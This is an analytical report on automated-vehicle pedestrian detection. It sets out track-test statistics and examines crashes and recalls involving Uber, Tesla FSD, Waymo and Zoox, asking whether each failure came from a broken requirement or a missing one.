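| 8 | 10/10 | 8/8 | 0/5 | 0/6 | 5/10 | 0/7 |
| 9 | 11/11 | 10/10 | 8/8 | 6/6 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| 11 | 10/10 | 6/6 | 3/6 | 4/7 | 8/8 | 12/12 |
| All | 96/104 | 78/86 | 54/81 | 48/71 | 79/96 | 80/95 |

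Vehicle 4 gave no warning in 19 runs with a crossing pedestrian dummy, but it warned in 15 of 19 runs when the dummy was standing or walking away. Vehicle 5 warned in all 28 crossing runs but in only 7 of 19 runs with the dummy standing or walking away. These opposite weaknesses nearly cancel out in the average over all the cars. Light had a larger effect on that average, with warnings in 92% of runs by day, 83% on high beam and 67% on low beam.

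For each vehicle and light condition, Hsu used Fisher's exact test to compare crossing with non-crossing runs. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the pedestrian's direction had no effect. This probability was below 5%, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, in seven of 33 comparisons: vehicle 5 in all three light conditions, vehicle 4 by day and on high beam, vehicle 7 by day, and vehicle 8 on high beam.

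With 33 comparisons, one or two could fall below the 5% cut-off by chance. Seven or more would do so in only about one in 1,000 such studies, so some of the differences are almost certainly real. It is harder to tell which ones, because a strict correction for 33 comparisons lowers the cut-off to 0.15%, and none of the seven meets it. The evidence against vehicle 4 is much stronger when its three light conditions are combined. If there were no real difference, the probability of a gap as large as 0 of 19 against 15 of 19 would be about one in two million.

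The lack of a significant difference between directions doesn't show that a car is reliable. Vehicles 6 and 8 never gave a warning on low beam, but Hsu's test counts them as consistent because they failed in both directions. The samples are also so small that the test can miss a large difference. A car that warned in two of six crossing runs and in all six runs in the other direction would still count as consistent, because the p-value would be 0.06.

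Even a perfect score is limited evidence of how often a detector will fail on the road. Vehicle 1 warned in all 54 of its runs. If these had been independent encounters, they would only put its miss rate below about 5.4%, with 95% confidence. They were not independent, because the same kind of dummy made the same few movements on an empty track, so Vehicle 1 might still miss a child with an umbrella every time.

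The test also uses warnings as a proxy for detections. When vehicle 4 gave no warning, its detector may have missed the dummy, or the detector may have found it and the planner wrongly predicted that the dummy would leave the car's path. Hsu attributes the inconsistent results to the uncertainty of neural networks, but only the detector's output could confirm that. A record of warnings also doesn't show whether the car braked. If it didn't, the cause makes no difference to the person on the road.

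A warning can also come too late. On low beam, vehicle 11's warnings for the running dummy came on average 0.06 seconds before the predicted collision, when the car was 0.7 metres away. They count as successes in the table. Hsu also concludes that cars took longer to detect pedestrians who were not crossing, because the recorded times were longer. But these are times to collision, so the longer times mean that the cars detected those pedestrians earlier.

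### A prediction to check on the road

To settle whether tests can show how often a detector will fail on the road, a carmaker would have to predict the failure rate and then check it on roads it hadn't used to make the prediction. It would freeze one version of its detector and publish the share of pedestrians it expected the detector to miss in daylight, in rain and with low-beam headlights, in a city where it had never collected images. Cars would then record encounters with pedestrians at random times, so that the sample included people the detector had missed. Labellers would mark every pedestrian, using lidar to help, without seeing the detector's output.

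Suppose the carmaker predicted that its detector would miss one pedestrian per 10,000 encounters. If that were correct, the detector would miss about 10 people in 100,000 independent encounters. A detector five times worse would miss about 50, which is easy to distinguish from 10. If the predictions held in several cities and kinds of weather, engineers would have good reason to trust test results for failures of about that frequency. If the detector missed about 50 people in conditions that the developers had already tested, more tests of the same kind would not justify a claim of one miss per million encounters.

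## Do crashes and recalls come from broken requirements or missing ones?

Crashes and recalls show where automated vehicles have failed. If most of these failures violated a written requirement, the remedy is more careful checking. If most happened in situations that no requirement covered, a vehicle could pass every check and still crash.

For each case, we ask whether the developers had foreseen the object or condition, and whether the vehicle detected it, classified it correctly and acted on it. We also ask whether the public documents contain enough information to answer these questions.

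### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

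Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to follow that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians had a set goal only near a crossing, and this woman was more than 100 metres from the nearest one. The software could still predict that she would cross, but only from her movements, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

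It never did so. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
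| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. When it first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, judging by the speeds in the log. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. But each time the classification changed, the software lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

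The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the car was to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

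The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. The system had reported no faults, so its part in the crash was a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. The design deliberately delayed braking and the car followed it, so an engineer who verified the software against that design would have found that it worked.

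The design also lacked a requirement to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, and the software's list of goals did not include such crossings. Uber knew that people crossed this way. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The misclassification is harder to explain. In one passage, the NTSB attributes it to where the woman was crossing and to a design that ignored pedestrians crossing in such places. In another, it says the system could identify pedestrians, and calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. In the log, the first classification came from radar and all the later ones from lidar, so the crash is poor evidence about camera-based detectors.

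A partial requirement could have exposed the problem without defining a pedestrian. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule is that an object must not change class, and the output broke this rule 5.2 seconds before impact. But Uber's software treated the woman as a new object each time it changed her class, so a monitor would have needed its own way of tracking her.

The car also had a second safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

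### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a person supervises, and it relies entirely on cameras. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility, and in March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

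NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had foreseen the general problem, and when it began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone, it developed a runtime monitor to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The alleged defect is in this monitor, which in the crashes NHTSA reviewed either failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

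This is the clearest case in which a regulator attributes crashes partly to detection. Tesla's requirements for the monitor are not public, so it is unclear whether the monitor broke one. If Tesla had required a warning within two seconds whenever fog cut the cameras' range below 100 metres, a late warning would be a broken requirement, and better testing in fog could have revealed it. If Tesla had never set such a limit, the same late warning would point to a missing requirement.

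NHTSA asked Tesla for the evidence that would settle this question in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. It asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many images of fog, glare and dust were in the training, validation and test sets, and how often the monitor missed poor visibility or reported it wrongly.

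NHTSA also asked whether Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" matched the system's intended capabilities. If it does, the ODD includes dense fog, and Tesla cannot treat a crash in dense fog as outside the system's limits.

The monitor must both detect the condition and give a warning that the driver notices. In 2024 Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asked what evidence supported the change. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

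Tesla has also updated the monitor. It began work in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

### Closed freeways, floods and smoke

Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly entered closed parts of freeways. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, they "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into Closed Highway Construction Lanes*. On 18 May, seven cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall in June, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

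Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that recognises a row of cones but drives between them to avoid a lorry needs a different rule about priorities, while one that fails to recognise the cones needs better perception. "Recognize" is also ambiguous, since a car might detect a sign without working out that it closes the ramp.

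Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In November, a few days after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing the remedy. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026), an entry in a public register of incidents with robots, describes these events. The June update evidently did not cover every way a car could end up in a closed lane, although the second recall may concern a different fault.

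Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 concerned how its cars responded to flooded lanes, not whether they detected them. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads its cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, then slow down without stopping. NHTSA confirmed that, as an interim remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, which made the ODD smaller until Waymo could correct the software.

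The robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). "Confused" in that headline could mean that a lidar mistakes smoke for a solid obstacle, that smoke hides a real obstacle from the cameras, or that the car perceives everything correctly but has no suitable rule for driving near a fire, so the word alone is not enough to count this recall as a detection failure.

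### Did the school-bus correction work?

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it.

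In October 2025, Waymo noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often. It developed a correction and installed it between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation ended, according to The Machine Record's entry on the inquiry.

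This shows that the incidents continued, but the correction may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy date, and the inquiry came about 50 weeks after that date. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. Most would then have happened after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2 to 0.6. School holidays and changes in how much the fleet drives would also affect the rate. To judge the correction, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

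The cars may also have passed buses for more than one reason. Waymo discovered the fault by studying an increase in these events, so some had probably happened before the August release. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but the school district in Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's correction could therefore have removed the fault and still left cars passing buses for other reasons. Verification would show only that a car no longer drives on because its software identifies it as blocking the bus, so validation would still have to show that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses.

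Waymo did not disclose in the filing what its "successful validation" involved. One obvious test is to replay the recorded failures with the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Uber had changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, to keep their earlier positions when their class changed, and to brake without the previous delay. In simulation, the new software recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But Uber's engineers knew the case they had to solve, so this result is weak evidence that the software would handle other encounters with pedestrians. A stronger test would use encounters that the engineers had not seen, with variations in the position of the bus, the traffic and the light.

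Developers also have to check that the correction has not caused new failures. The school-bus fault itself arose from a change to the prediction of other road users, and nothing in Waymo's account links that change to school buses. Developers can rerun a large library of old scenarios to look for negative flips, the cases that only the new version gets wrong. This check is particularly important for learned components, but Waymo did not disclose whether the prediction method it changed was learned.

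Finally, developers can count violations on the road, which takes much less driving than measuring the rate of fatal crashes. Suppose 3,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus a week. If the encounters are independent, the rule of three implies that a week without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 100 school weeks without a violation, and Waymo would probably have changed the software many times by then.

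The cars' own count would leave out any school bus they misclassified as an ordinary lorry. Reports from school districts and police can fill some of this gap because they do not depend on the cars' perception.

### Requirements that conflict

The answers to the opening questions differ widely between the cases:

| Case | Foreseen? | Detected? | Classified correctly? | Right response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
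| Uber, Tempe | In operator training, but not in the software | Yes | No | No |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Yes | Poor visibility: not at all or too late. Vehicle ahead: lost or missed in some crashes | Undisclosed | Warnings late or absent |
| Waymo, closed freeways | Undisclosed | Unclear | Closure signs not recognised in Phoenix; otherwise unclear | No |
| Waymo, flooded lanes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowed but might not stop |
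| Waymo, school buses | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Stopped, then drove on |
| Zoox, smoke | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Broken requirements are easy to find at the level of the whole vehicle. Traffic law already requires drivers to stop for school buses and stay out of closed lanes. But these requirements do not show which component an engineer should correct, and most of the documents do not clearly identify the detector as the cause.

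In several cases, two sensible requirements conflicted. Uber wanted its car to brake for people but also to avoid needless emergency braking. Waymo wanted its cars to wait for school buses but also to keep out of their way. On freeways, avoiding other hazards may have taken priority over staying out of a construction zone. A component could pass a separate test for each requirement and still fail when both applied. The developers lacked a correct rule for which requirement comes first, and they could have looked for that gap by testing combinations of requirements on the whole vehicle.

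None of the documents traces a failure to the lack of a complete definition of "pedestrian". The Tempe crash comes closest, because a woman pushing a bicycle is near the boundary between pedestrian and cyclist. But she would not count as a vehicle under any reasonable definition, and the software might have predicted her path under any of these labels if it had kept her earlier positions.

### Failures that never reach a public document

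The six cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is, because some failures are more likely to become public than others. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine Tesla crashes through mandatory crash reports or the press, and of the other two from Tesla. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had kept it from consistently identifying such crashes, and the agency believes some may be missing from the count. A near miss, such as an undetected pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement in time, is even less likely to be reported. When a robotaxi drives past a school bus, there are witnesses, which may be one reason failures to respond correctly are so prominent in these cases.

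The causes are also unevenly documented. The NTSB had the Tempe car's logs and 20 months to study them, but that car was a prototype running 2018 software. Manufacturers write their own recall descriptions, usually in a few sentences, and do not publish the requirements their components had to meet. Waymo's "and/or" leaves it unclear whether the seven cars in the Bay Area failed to recognise a construction zone, recognised it and drove in anyway, or did some of each.
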